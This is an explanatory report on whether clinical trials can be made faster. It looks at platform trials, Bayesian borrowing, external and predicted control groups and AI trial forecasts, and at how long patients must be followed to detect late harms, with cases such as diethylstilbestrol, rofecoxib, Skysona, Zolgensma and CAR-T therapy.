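Sharing a control group reduces the number of participants needed. Testing four drugs in separate trials, with 60 people in each group, takes 480 people, 240 of them in control groups. Testing all four in one trial with a single control group of 60 takes 300. Making the control group larger than the others is more efficient, because every comparison depends on it. For *k* drugs tested together, the control group should be about √*k* times as large as each drug group, or about twice as large for four drugs.

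Hardy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the efficiency of platform trials relative to stand-alone trials*, simulated how much time a platform trial saves. The simulated trials tested four antibiotics for severe resistant infections, with a new drug ready every six months and death within 28 days as the outcome. With 60 people per group, four separate trials took a median of 32 months from the first enrollment to the end of the last trial. A platform that added the drugs at the same intervals and compared each one only with controls enrolled at the same time took 22 to 23 months.

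The platform saves time mainly because its hospitals are already open. The fourth drug starts at month 18 in both cases. Testing it takes 14 months in a separate trial, because new hospitals have to join one by one, but four or five months on the platform.

The first drug gains nothing from this. On its own, it would have had an answer in 13 months. Hardy and colleagues also simulated a platform that started all four drugs together, which took 19 months because the drugs had to share the available patients. A company with the first drug could therefore wait six months longer for its answer if it joined such a platform. The simulation assumes that nobody drops out and that the platform opens as easily as an ordinary trial.

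Opening a platform can take longer. In its revised draft guidance *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (June 2026), the FDA warns that complexity can increase start-up time and that a sponsor may need several meetings with the agency before applying. In interviews for *Barriers and Facilitators of Platform Trials*, people who run these trials said that recruitment is faster and new groups are easier to open once the infrastructure exists. Those are opinions, but they are consistent with the simulation.

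The draft generally limits the main comparison to control participants who could have received the drug when they enrolled. Medical care and the mix of patients can change during a long trial, so a drug tested in the fourth year could look better than it is when compared with controls from the first year. Using the older controls would save recruitment time, but the FDA expects that to be justified in only a few cases, such as some rare diseases.

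The agency doesn't usually ask for stricter significance limits when a platform tests many drugs, since separate trials of those drugs would not need them either. However, a shared control group links the errors. If its members happen to do unusually badly, several useless drugs can look effective at once. The revision also adds advice on testing one drug in several diseases. RAPS reported that a group representing trial sites questioned whether the guidance was practical for those sites.

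### Time to an answer in five platforms

How long a platform takes to produce an answer depends largely on how quickly its main outcome appears.

| Platform and treatment | Main outcome | Comparison began | First result announced | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY, dexamethasone | Death within 28 days | March 2020 | June 2020 | 3 months |
| REMAP-CAP, tocilizumab | Survival and days without organ support, over 21 days | April 2020 | November 2020 | 7 months |
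| HEALEY, verdiperstat | Decline in function over 24 weeks | Mid-2020 | September 2022 | About 2 years |
| I-SPY 2, veliparib with carboplatin | No invasive cancer left at surgery | 2010 | December 2013 | About 3½ years |
| STAMPEDE, abiraterone | Death from any cause | November 2011 | June 2017 | 5½ years |

RECOVERY tested treatments for people in British hospitals with COVID-19. It found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%. The trial was quick because patients were plentiful, about a quarter of those on usual care died within 28 days, and it collected little data on each person. A separate trial of dexamethasone in the same hospitals could probably have finished about as quickly. The platform's advantage was that it could test other treatments against largely the same control patients. By the end of June 2020, it had also found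 that hydroxychloroquine and lopinavir–ritonavir did not reduce deaths.

REMAP-CAP had been enrolling intensive-care patients with pneumonia since 2016, and its planners had designed it to switch to a pandemic disease. That saved start-up time, but the investigators still had to find enough critically ill patients. Their steroid comparison never finished because they stopped assigning patients to go without steroids when RECOVERY announced its result. By then they had estimated a 93% probability that a fixed course of hydrocortisone helped, below the 99% threshold they had set.

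STAMPEDE, a British prostate cancer platform trial, began in 2005 and took almost ten years to show that docetaxel lengthens life. It added abiraterone in 2011, and that comparison took a little over half as long. The stand-alone abiraterone trial started enrolling 15 months after STAMPEDE's comparison did, yet both reported in June 2017. The stand-alone trial's patients had more dangerous cancers and died sooner, so this doesn't show that platforms are slow. But because the outcome was survival, the time to a result depended more on how quickly patients died than on having hospitals already open. STAMPEDE finished enrolling patients for abiraterone in January 2014, more than three years before reporting the result.

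I-SPY 2 screens breast cancer drugs given before surgery. A treatment "graduates" when the results so far predict a high chance of success in a 300-person phase 3 trial. The combination of veliparib and carboplatin graduated after only 72 patients had received it. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* explains that the phase 3 trial that followed separated the effects of the two drugs, and in 2017 it showed that the benefit came from carboplatin. The cancer disappeared in 58% of patients who received carboplatin with standard chemotherapy, 53% of those who also received veliparib and 31% of those on chemotherapy alone. Although the combination graduated quickly, learning that veliparib added nothing took about seven years in all.

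The HEALEY platform tests drugs for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Because the drugs share placebo patients, each participant has a three-in-four chance of getting a drug. Between July 2020 and January 2025, the platform produced results for seven drugs, none of which met its main goal. Each result took about two years or somewhat more, but one arrived about every eight months on average. The platform considerably increased the number of drugs tested in a given time, but each test still required time for enrollment and 24 weeks of treatment.

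### Borrowing from earlier trials

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what researchers believed about the drug before the trial. Combining the prior with the new data gives the posterior, an updated distribution. If the prior includes results from an earlier trial, the new trial can be smaller.

Suppose an earlier trial found that a drug raised the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) of 5 points. A new trial of the same size gives the same estimate and standard error. Combining the two leaves the estimate at 10 points but cuts the standard error to about 3.5. The new trial would have needed twice as many participants to be that precise alone.

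Borrowing can also hide a disappointing result. If the new trial finds an improvement of only 2 points, its own data give about a 66% probability that the drug helps at all. Adding the earlier trial in full raises that to 96%. Statisticians can give the earlier data less weight, but then the new trial has to be larger.

The FDA described when it might accept such an analysis in FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance issued in January. A company would usually have to show that the posterior probability of a large enough benefit exceeds a threshold agreed in advance:

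Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the drug's true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. When a trial uses Bayesian methods only to manage its early looks at the data, the company can set c so that a useless drug has no more than the usual chance of passing. When the trial borrows earlier results, that limit may not be appropriate, and the conclusion depends heavily on whether the prior is right. The FDA therefore wants companies to simulate what would happen if the new data contradicted the old, including when the drug has no effect.

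One precedent is Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents repeated *C. difficile* infections. The FDA approved it in 2022, after a phase 3 analysis that formally included phase 2 data. The agency has also considered analyses that borrowed adult results as supporting evidence for two diabetes drugs in children, after its reviewers concluded that the disease was similar enough in adults and children. Companies have most often proposed borrowing for children and for rare diseases, where a full-sized trial may be impossible.

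Borrowing saves time by reducing enrollment. Halving the enrollment period of the average phase 3 trial would save 254 days, but would not shorten the time after the last participant enters. Agreeing on the prior may take up part of that saving, since the FDA tells companies to allow time for it in their plans.

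## Can past patients or simulated patients replace a control group?

A trial that borrows earlier results usually still enrolls some control patients. Companies would save more time by enrolling none, because half the participants in a typical trial are in the control group. People often confuse three ways of using old data or computer models to shrink or replace a control group. An external control arm consists of real patients from medical records or earlier trials. Prognostic adjustment keeps the randomized control group but adds a prediction of how each participant would do without the drug, so the trial needs fewer participants. In a simulated trial, a computer generates both the patients and their results, and nobody takes the drug. Companies add to the confusion by calling all kinds of predicted patients "digital twins".

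### Control patients from outside the trial

People who join trials are often healthier than the patients in hospital records, so a direct comparison can make a drug look better than it is. Suppose 80% of a trial's participants are fit and 20% are frail, while in the records 40% are fit and 60% are frail. Without the drug, 80% of fit patients and 40% of frail ones survive for a year. One-year survival is then 56% in the records but would be 72% in the trial even without the drug, so a drug with no effect would appear to save 16 people in every hundred.

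Weighting corrects this by counting each fit patient in the records twice and each frail one as a third of a person, which gives the records the same mix as the trial. Matching pairs each participant with a similar outside patient and discards the rest. Both methods lose information. After the weighting in this example, 100 patients from the records provide about as much information as 60 would have if the records had started with the right mix. To balance many characteristics, statisticians usually combine them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with those characteristics would be in the trial rather than in the records.

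Neither method can correct for a difference that nobody recorded, a problem called unmeasured confounding. If the records don't show who was frail, the 16-point error remains even with a database ten times as large, because more data would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

Outside controls can also go out of date, like the older controls in a platform trial. In *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, Yang (2026) warns that this can happen quickly when the standard treatment changes. Control patients can differ even between two trials of the same drug. On December 3, 2026, Biogen announced that its drug litifilimab had missed its main goal in two phase 3 trials in systemic lupus, and that patients on placebo had responded more often than those in phase 2. The drug would have looked better if Biogen had used the phase 2 placebo patients as controls.

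A comparison can also go wrong if the analysis counts survival from a date before patients entered the trial. Suppose patients with a certain cancer live for a median of 12 months after diagnosis and die at a constant rate. A trial enrolls people four months after diagnosis, but the analysis counts everyone's survival from diagnosis. Nobody in the trial can have died in the first four months, so the trial's median survival will be 16 months even if the drug does nothing.

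In 2019, FDA reviewers found this kind of mismatch, among other problems, in a comparison submitted by the maker of the myeloma drug selinexor. The company counted outside patients' survival from the failure of their last treatment, so that group included people who never started another one, whereas everyone in the trial had lived long enough to start selinexor. The FDA approved the drug that year based on its response rate rather than this comparison. Researchers can avoid this error by counting survival in both groups from the same event, such as the start of a third treatment, and applying the trial's entry rules to the outside patients at that moment. *Real‐world evidence to support regulatory decision‐making for medicines* concludes that good design and analysis can reduce some biases but may not remove every systematic difference.

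### Approvals and repeated trials

According to *Real‐World Data and Real‐World Evidence in Regulatory Decision Making*, US regulations usually reserve historical controls for special circumstances, most often serious, rare diseases for which a randomized trial would be impractical or unethical.

In 2017 the FDA approved cerliponase alfa for a form of Batten disease, a fatal brain disorder that takes away children's ability to walk and talk. The evidence was a comparison of 22 treated children with 42 untreated ones from a study of the disease's natural course. Untreated children decline so predictably that it was hard to attribute a large benefit to pre-existing differences between the groups.

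In 2023 the FDA approved eflornithine to prevent relapse in children with neuroblastoma, a nerve-cell cancer. The main analysis matched 90 treated children with 270 from an earlier trial, and the hazard ratio for relapse, death or another cancer was 0.48. Because the children were not randomized, the FDA also looked at other ways of choosing and analyzing the controls, which gave ratios from 0.43 to 0.59. These analyses can show whether the result depends on a particular statistical choice, but an unmeasured difference between the two trials could bias all of them.

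Researchers have tested external controls by rebuilding the control groups of randomized trials whose results they already knew. In 2020 Gillis Carrigan and colleagues did this for lung cancer trials using US electronic health records. Their estimates of the drugs' effect on survival were close to the trials' own estimates in 10 of 11 comparisons.

Single replications often have too few patients to be very informative. *Constructing an External Control Arm Using the French REALYSA Cohort* compared 410 trial patients with Hodgkin lymphoma with 191 outside patients who received the same treatment. After weighting, the hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.98, almost exactly the 1.0 expected from identical groups. But its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 1.62, so hidden bias could still have been as large as the effect of a good drug. *Feasibility of a prospective real-time monitoring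 system capturing real-world data* replaced the 70 control patients in a leukemia trial with 51 matched outside patients. Two-year survival was 18% among the outside patients and 23% in the real control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drug showed no significant effect against either group.

The largest test, RCT-DUPLICATE, used US insurance claims to imitate 32 randomized trials. It took both the treated and the untreated patients from the claims, so it was more a test of the records than of external control arms. The claims and the trials agreed on statistical significance in 75% of cases. Agreement was 94% for the 16 trials that the claims could imitate closely and 56% for the other 16. The researchers grouped the trials this way after the fact, which may exaggerate the contrast, but it makes sense that records work better when they contain what the trial measured.

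Past patients often cannot replace a control group. Russek, Peltner and Haenisch (2025), in *Supplementing Single‐Arm Trials with External Control Arms*, checked whether five German data sources could supply controls for trials in which everyone got the drug. They required the data to contain all of a trial's important entry criteria and at least one of its main endpoints. The data met both requirements for only 10 of 379 breast cancer trials and 2 of 11 ALS trials.

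When suitable records exist, replacing the whole control group would halve the enrollment period. Based on phase 3 averages, this would save 254 days, but it would not shorten the follow-up. Companies can also use data from outside patients earlier in a drug's development, when less depends on the result. *Application of Real-World Data to External Control Groups* suggests using these data to set a benchmark for a small cancer trial with no control group, so that the company can decide whether to test the drug in a larger trial.

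### A predicted outcome for each participant

Patients' outcomes vary a great deal even without treatment, which makes a drug's effect harder to detect. Prognostic adjustment removes the predictable part of that variation. Statisticians train a model on control patients from earlier trials. Using measurements taken before treatment begins, the model then predicts how each new participant would do without the drug. The final analysis includes this prediction:

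Y = β₀ + τT + β₁S + error

Y is the participant's actual outcome, S is the predicted one, and T is 1 for people on the drug and 0 for controls. τ is the drug's effect, which the trial is meant to estimate, and the β terms are fitted to the data.

Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, worked out how many participants this saves. If the groups are equal in size and the predictions are equally good in both:

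participants needed with adjustment = (1 − ρ²) × participants needed without it

Here ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. With ρ = 0.5, the trial needs 25% fewer participants, or about 442 people instead of the average phase 3 trial's 589. If people kept joining at the same rate, the 508-day enrollment period would be about 127 days shorter. Follow-up would take just as long, so the whole trial would be about 10% shorter.

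In a randomized trial, a poor prediction makes the method less useful but does not bias the result, because the error affects both groups equally and cancels out. The error does bias the result if a company drops the control group and compares treated patients with the predictions. Suppose a model predicts that Alzheimer's patients on placebo will worsen by 2.1 points, but they would actually worsen by 1.66, as in the lecanemab trial. A drug with no effect would then appear to prevent 0.44 points of decline, about as much as lecanemab did. Yang points out that researchers cannot detect this bias from the trial's data unless the trial has its own control patients. Even a model that accurately predicted past patients' outcomes may be wrong about current patients.

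The gains so far are smaller than 25%. Schuler and colleagues trained a model on data from 6,919 Alzheimer's patients and reached a correlation of 0.44, which would allow 19% fewer participants. One section of a standard memory test had a correlation of 0.39 on its own, enough for a 15% reduction. Over a 508-day enrollment period, the model would save about 98 days and the single test score about 77, so machine learning would add only three weeks to the savings. Schuler and colleagues worked for Unlearn.AI, which sells such predictions, so they had a commercial interest in showing a large benefit.

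Yang cites a reanalysis of another Alzheimer's trial, AWARE, in which adjustment reduced unexplained variation by 9–15%, equivalent to about 46 to 76 days of enrollment. *A Weighted Prognostic Covariate Adjustment Method* (2023) describes a planning exercise that cut the control group by 20%, which in a trial with equal groups means only 10% fewer people overall. None of these figures comes from a trial that finished sooner because of the method.

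The correlation may also be lower in a new trial than in the data used to build the model. *On the relevance of prognostic information for clinical trials* (Siegfried, 2021) gives a formula for the loss. If a perfect prediction would explain 25% of the variation and the model's prediction has a correlation of 0.8 with the perfect one, the trial needs 16% fewer participants (0.25 × 0.8²) rather than 25% fewer. Enrollment would then be about 81 days shorter instead of 127. A company that had planned on a 25% reduction would have too few participants and could miss a real effect.

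In September 2022, the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* accepted the method as the main analysis in phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a memory score. The opinion doesn't cover trials that count deaths or heart attacks. A company may in principle enroll fewer people if it allows for uncertainty about the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes and the trial stays large enough for its other purposes. The agency did not endorse any particular way of building the model, and it expects companies to justify using the method over ordinary adjustment for baseline measurements like the memory score.

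European regulators still have doubts about using adjustment to make trials smaller. According to minutes of a May 2026 meeting published by EFSPI (2026), a federation of drug-industry statisticians, regulators' statisticians had received few applications using combined prediction scores. They disliked scores that nobody can interpret, and some questioned whether adjustment should reduce sample sizes at all, since a trial also has to study safety and subgroups. The industry statisticians asked why a score needs to be interpretable if it is only used to improve precision. They also argued that adjusting can be better than shrinking a trial by narrowing the entry criteria or changing the endpoint. That seems right for the main result, but it does not address the concern about safety.

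### Trials without patients

Companies can also use predictions to make decisions before a trial ends. Yang describes models that forecast the rest of each participant's results from the visits so far. If the forecast is favorable, the company can start planning its next trial months earlier, which shortens the gap between trials, though the current trial still has to finish.

Researchers can simulate an entire trial before anyone enrolls. In the version Yang describes, a model generates patients and their responses, and statisticians repeat the planned analysis many times to compare entry criteria, sample sizes and endpoints. This can prevent a badly designed trial. But errors in the simulated patients carry over into their responses, and the result depends on what the model assumes about the drug.

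Some companies go further and predict whether a particular drug will work. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026), a Reuters story that KSL also carried in October, describes forecasts by BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up. In July the company gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials, and five of the first six were correct. It predicted success for a melanoma vaccine and a pneumococcal vaccine, failure for the heart drug ziltivekimab, and a weak benefit for another heart drug, Wainua. It also predicted that del-desiran, a muscular dystrophy drug from Novartis, would fail. Investors had expected del-desiran to succeed, and Novartis shares fell 11% when it failed.

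The wrong forecast was for pelacarsen, which lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. BioinvestGPT predicted success, but the drug did not reduce major heart attacks or strokes. The company's co-founder told Beasley that "we got the mechanism wrong" because the model had left out inherited differences in the particle's size. A simulation can't correct for biology its makers omitted, and the trial revealed the omission.

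BioinvestGPT had also predicted that litifilimab would fail in systemic lupus. *Litifilimab Meets Primary End Point in CLE, Misses in SLE* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the two trials had identical designs and enrolled 549 and 561 patients. Because they tested the same drug in the same disease, predicting both failures counts as closer to one more correct forecast than to two. The forecast may also have been easy, because a Biogen executive had told Beasley that only two biologic drugs had ever won approval for lupus, and a model trained on past results would therefore tend to predict failure.

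BioinvestGPT made its forecasts before the results came out, so it could not have fitted them to the outcomes. But six forecasts are too few to measure its accuracy. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the company's true accuracy runs from 36% to nearly 100%. Coin tossing is also too low a standard, because about 58% of phase 3 trials succeed and someone who always predicted success would be right that often. A test would need about 35 forecasts to have an 80% chance of showing that a model with 80% accuracy does better than 58%.

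Even a reliable forecast would only help a company choose which trials to run. Suppose a company has 100 drugs ready for phase 3, of which 58 would succeed, and a model that correctly identifies 80% of the drugs that would succeed and 80% of those that would fail. If the company tests only the drugs predicted to succeed, it runs about 55 trials instead of 100, and about 46 of them succeed. A larger share of trials succeed, which improves throughput, but each trial takes as long as before. The medical chief of QuantHealth, another simulation company, told Beasley that human trials will always be necessary, although he expects it will soon be unethical to run trials that will probably fail.

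The company in this example would also abandon about 12 drugs that work. It would probably not discover those mistakes, because nobody would run the trials that could reveal them.

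## How long must people be followed before a treatment can be called safe?

Smaller and shorter trials collect less information about side effects. Adding participants can reveal a rare harm, but not one that takes years to appear. A very large trial will quickly find liver damage that affects one person in 5,000 within weeks of taking a drug, but even a trial of a million people won't show in its first year that a drug causes cancer after 20 years.

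### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose each treated person has a probability p of a certain harm. The chance that a trial of n people includes no case at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

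p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of 300 people has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

The international guideline ICH E1 is the main standard for drugs taken for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) is the European edition. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to the guideline's patient numbers.

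| Length of treatment | People treated | Highest likely rate if nobody has the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any length | About 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Six months | 300–600 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| One year | 100 | 3 in 100 |

Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterize harms that affect fewer than one person in 1,000. Companies often test more people than the guideline recommends. For long-term drugs approved in Europe from 2000 to 2010, the median number of people tested was 2,338, which lowers the bound to about 1 in 780.

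The rule of three works best for harms that almost never happen without the drug. Heart attacks also happen without the drug, so a few cases in the treated group don't show that the drug caused them. If 1% of untreated people have a heart attack each year and a drug doubles the rate, a trial needs about 88 heart attacks to have 90% power to detect the increase, by Schoenfeld's formula. That would take about 5,900 people followed for a year, half of them on the drug.

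ICH E1 asks for so few people at one year because most side effects first appear, and are most frequent, in the first few months. It also acknowledges that information on how side effects depend on the length of treatment is incomplete. Companies have to collect more long-term data if animal studies, related drugs or the drug's behavior in the body suggest a late harm, but they don't have to follow people longer to look for harms that nobody suspects. The guideline adds little waiting, since companies can usually apply for approval with six-month data. The United States and Japan want the one-year data before they approve the drug, while Europe may accept them afterward.

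### Diethylstilbestrol and rofecoxib

From the 1940s, American doctors tried to prevent miscarriage by giving millions of pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, the hormone that later harmed men in the prostate cancer trials. A Chicago trial of about 1,600 women showed in 1953 that it didn't prevent miscarriage, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues described eight young women with a vaginal cancer that doctors had hardly ever seen in women so young. Seven of their mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol while pregnant with them, but none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. Later that year, the FDA advised against using the drug in pregnancy.

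About one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed this cancer, typically in her late teens or early twenties. Roughly 800 women in the Chicago trial took the hormone, and they would have had about 400 daughters. Even if researchers had followed all the daughters for 20 years, they would have expected fewer than one case. A trial ten times as large might have found four, but it would have taken just as long.

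Herbst needed only eight patients to find the link because the cancer was so unusual. A late increase in a common disease is much harder to notice. In 2011 Robert Hoover and colleagues reported that 3.9% of exposed daughters had developed breast cancer between the ages of 40 and 55, compared with 2.2% of unexposed women. By then, most of the daughters were over 40.

Researchers disagreed about whether the harm from rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, appeared late. In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients published in 2000, people on rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as people on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The company withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a trial in 2,586 people with a history of growths in the colon. In that trial, 46 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or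 other clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo.

The published report stated that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. If so, short-term users were safe and shorter trials could not have detected the danger. But in 2006 the investigators acknowledged that they had not used the statistical test they had described. The correct test gave a p-value of 0.07 instead of 0.01 for a change in risk over time, and they withdrew the statement about 18 months. In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials and found that the extra risk was already borderline significant by June 2001. Ross and some of his colleagues had been paid consultants for people suing Merck, though the trial data were Merck's own.

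A p-value of 0.07 does not prove that the risk began with the first pill, because the trial was too small to show when it began. If the hazard ratio was 1.92 from the first day, as the average event rates in the colon trial suggest, a trial of 10,000 people could have revealed the danger in about ten months, but that trial would have found nothing if the risk began after 18 months. The pooled trials make a risk from the first day more likely, so much of the five-year wait was probably avoidable.

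### Cancers after gene and cell therapy

Some gene therapies insert new DNA into the chromosomes of a patient's cells. The DNA usually includes a promoter, a stretch that switches on the gene next to it. If the promoter lands beside a gene that drives cell growth, it can push the cell toward cancer. *Gammaretroviral Vectors* describes early trials in Paris and London that treated 20 boys born with a severe immune deficiency. The treatment helped 17 of them, but five developed leukemia two to six years later. One reason for the delay is that a cell usually needs other mutations as well before it becomes cancerous.

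A similar delay affected Skysona, a treatment for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' brains. Doctors remove a boy's blood stem cells, use a disabled virus to add a working gene and return the cells. When the FDA approved Skysona in September 2022, based on two 24-month trials, 3 of the 67 boys treated in trials had developed blood cancer. By July 2025, the number had risen to 10 of the same 67, with diagnoses between 14 months and 10 years after treatment (FDA, 2025).

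Duncan, Bledsoe and colleagues (2024) report in *Hematologic Cancer after Gene Therapy for Cerebral Adrenoleukodystrophy* that the first seven cases of blood cancer appeared 14, 26, 28, 36, 42, 57 and 92 months after treatment. Only the first falls within the 24 months that each trial lasted. With ten times as many boys, researchers would probably have seen several cases in that time and recognized the danger earlier, because delays vary and a larger group contains more short ones. But they still could not have known that at least 15% of the boys would be affected. The usual 95% confidence interval for 3 cases out of 67, which allows for chance but not for cancers that haven't appeared yet, reaches only 12.5%.

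In August 2025 the FDA restricted Skysona to boys without a well-matched stem cell donor. It may still be the best choice for them, since CGTLive reports 81% survival over four years without blood cancer or major disability.

Zolgensma, a Novartis gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, uses a different virus, AAV, whose DNA mostly stays outside the chromosomes. *Novartis reveals cancer cases possibly linked to gene therapy Zolgensma* (Gardner, 2026) reported nine cases of cancer among recipients. Doctors had treated more than 6,000 patients, according to *Zolgensma Tumors Turn AAV Cancer Risk From Theory Into Evidence* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). Those numbers alone would not establish a risk, because roughly 20 in every 100,000 young American children develop cancer each year. At that rate, about five cases would be expected among 6,000 children followed for an average of four years.

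The tumors themselves provide better evidence. On November 6, 2026, the FDA (2026) announced that it was investigating a serious risk of malignancy linked to the gene therapy Zolgensma. Three tumors involved GLI1, a gene that can cause cancer when it is too active, and in two of them Zolgensma's promoter had landed in or just before that gene (Newsroom America, 2026). The FDA still considers the therapy's benefits greater than its risks.

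CAR-T cell therapy adds a gene to T cells, a type of immune cell, so that they attack a patient's blood cancer. In November 2023 the FDA began investigating whether the treatment could cause new T-cell cancers. By the following January it was reviewing 22 reports, according to *FDA adds new warning to CAR-T therapies* in Becker's Hospital Review. By then, American clinics had given more than 27,000 treatments, or about 1,200 for each report. At that rate, a trial of 100 patients would have had about an 8% chance of including a case.

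Some of these cancers could develop within weeks, according to Oncology Nursing News. It also cites an analysis in which second cancers of all kinds made up 536 of 12,394 adverse-event reports. That 4.3% is a share of reports, not patients, and doctors do not report every case. Most patients had also had chemotherapy, which can itself cause cancer. At Stanford, one of 724 patients developed a T-cell lymphoma, and the added gene was not in the tumor. According to The Hospitalist, most specialists think the risk of second cancers is no greater than after other cancer treatments.

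The FDA put a boxed warning, its strongest type, on all six CAR-T products then on sale and advised lifelong monitoring. In June 2025 it dropped the special restrictions on hospitals that give CAR-T, which it had imposed because of dangerous immune and nerve reactions soon after treatment (FDA, 2025). Doctors had learned to manage those reactions within eight years of the first approval. The agency still required manufacturers to follow patients for 15 years to look for second cancers.

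### How often do problems emerge after approval?

In the best-known count of safety problems after approval, Downing and colleagues (2017, summarized in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*) tracked all 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Seventy-one of them (32%) had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new or stronger boxed warning, or an FDA safety communication. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals.

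Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues published a newer count, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, in February 2026. It covered 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, and the FDA had taken similar actions on 130 of them (23%). A 2007 law gave the agency more power to demand safety studies and label changes. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after it. Over the whole follow-up, however, the timing did not differ significantly.

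Problems are found more often after a short testing program. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. This percentage can't be compared with the other two because it also counts ordinary new warnings. Six drugs received new boxed warnings and two left the market for safety reasons.

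These medians don't measure how long a harm takes to develop. A drug that harms one user in 10,000 within a week may go unnoticed for years if few people take it. Among the more recent approvals that Doernberg and colleagues examined, drugs for rare diseases went about eight times as long before a first safety action, and AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* cites their few users as a reason. Some problems take much longer to emerge than any of the medians. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study in which half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and a drug's estimated chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal reached 20% over 25 years.

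### Two years in rats, fifteen years in people

Before approving a drug that people will take for six months or more, regulators usually want to know whether it causes cancer in rodents. Companies give it to rats for two years, most of a rat's life, and then examine the animals' organs for tumors. They also test it in mice, either for two years or for about six months in a strain with an added cancer gene that makes tumors appear sooner.

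Rats develop tumors within two years that might take decades to appear in people, but their tumors don't always predict human ones. In 1998 Eli Lilly stopped its trials of teriparatide, an osteoporosis drug, because rats given it for most of their lives had developed bone cancer. The FDA approved the drug in 2002 with a boxed warning and required long-term surveillance. It removed the warning about 18 years later, in 2020, after studies had not found more bone cancer in patients than expected.

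Since 2022 an addition to the international guideline ICH S1B has let companies argue that a two-year rat study would add nothing useful. They can cite what is known about the drug's target, the drug's effects on hormones, immunity and DNA, and the results of shorter rat studies. When regulators tested this approach before adopting it, in about a quarter of cases they all agreed with the company that the study was unnecessary. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace many animal tests with human cells and computer models, starting with antibody drugs. Researchers will need a long time to find out how well such methods predict human cancers, because they have to wait for the cancers to appear.

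Skipping the rat study saves money and animals, but it usually won't bring approval forward by two years. Companies normally run it alongside their human trials, and Getz and colleagues found that the average phase 2 and phase 3 trials together lasted more than six years. The rat study delays approval only if the company starts it late or the human trials finish unusually quickly.

Gene therapies often cannot go through the standard rodent test, since the product may be a patient's own cells. The maker of Skysona did not study whether it causes cancer in animals. The FDA relies more on following patients. Its 2020 guidance recommends 15 years of follow-up for treatments that insert DNA with the kinds of virus used in Skysona and the early immune deficiency trials. It recommends up to 15 years for gene editing and up to five for AAV. In the later years, follow-up can be mainly a yearly questionnaire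 or phone call.

Fifteen years of follow-up is longer than any delay seen so far among the boys who received Skysona, but shorter than the delays seen after diethylstilbestrol. Long studies also lose patients. If 5% of those remaining lose touch each year, fewer than half are left after 15 years.

### Approving first and watching afterward

Regulators approve gene therapies without waiting for 15 years of follow-up, as they allowed vaccines to be used in 2020 with two months of safety data. They keep looking for harm while people use the treatment. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects, registries follow people with a particular disease or treatment, and networks such as the FDA's Sentinel System search insurance claims and health records.

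A large network of claims data can greatly shorten the search for a rare harm from a common drug. If a network contained 100,000 people on rofecoxib and 100,000 similar people on something else, a risk that began on the first day would produce about 99 events, enough for 90% power, in just over two weeks. In practice it would take longer, because claims arrive late and analysts would have to rule out other explanations for a difference between groups that nobody had randomized. If the risk began only after 18 months, even a perfect network could not detect it sooner.

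Studies that follow only treated patients can do little more than confirm known side effects. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 studies that Korean regulators had required, and none had a comparison group. Japan has been moving toward studies in health-record databases, where researchers can often find comparable patients. *Regulatory-required post-marketing database studies in Japan* identified 85 such studies by December 2023, 81 of which concerned safety.

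Safety questions can take a long time to answer even when the data exist. Doctors had been prescribing opioids for decades when FDA added new warnings about long-term use to the labels in December 2025. FDA's *CDER Postmarketing Studies that Used Real-World Evidence* lists these warnings, which the agency based on observational studies.

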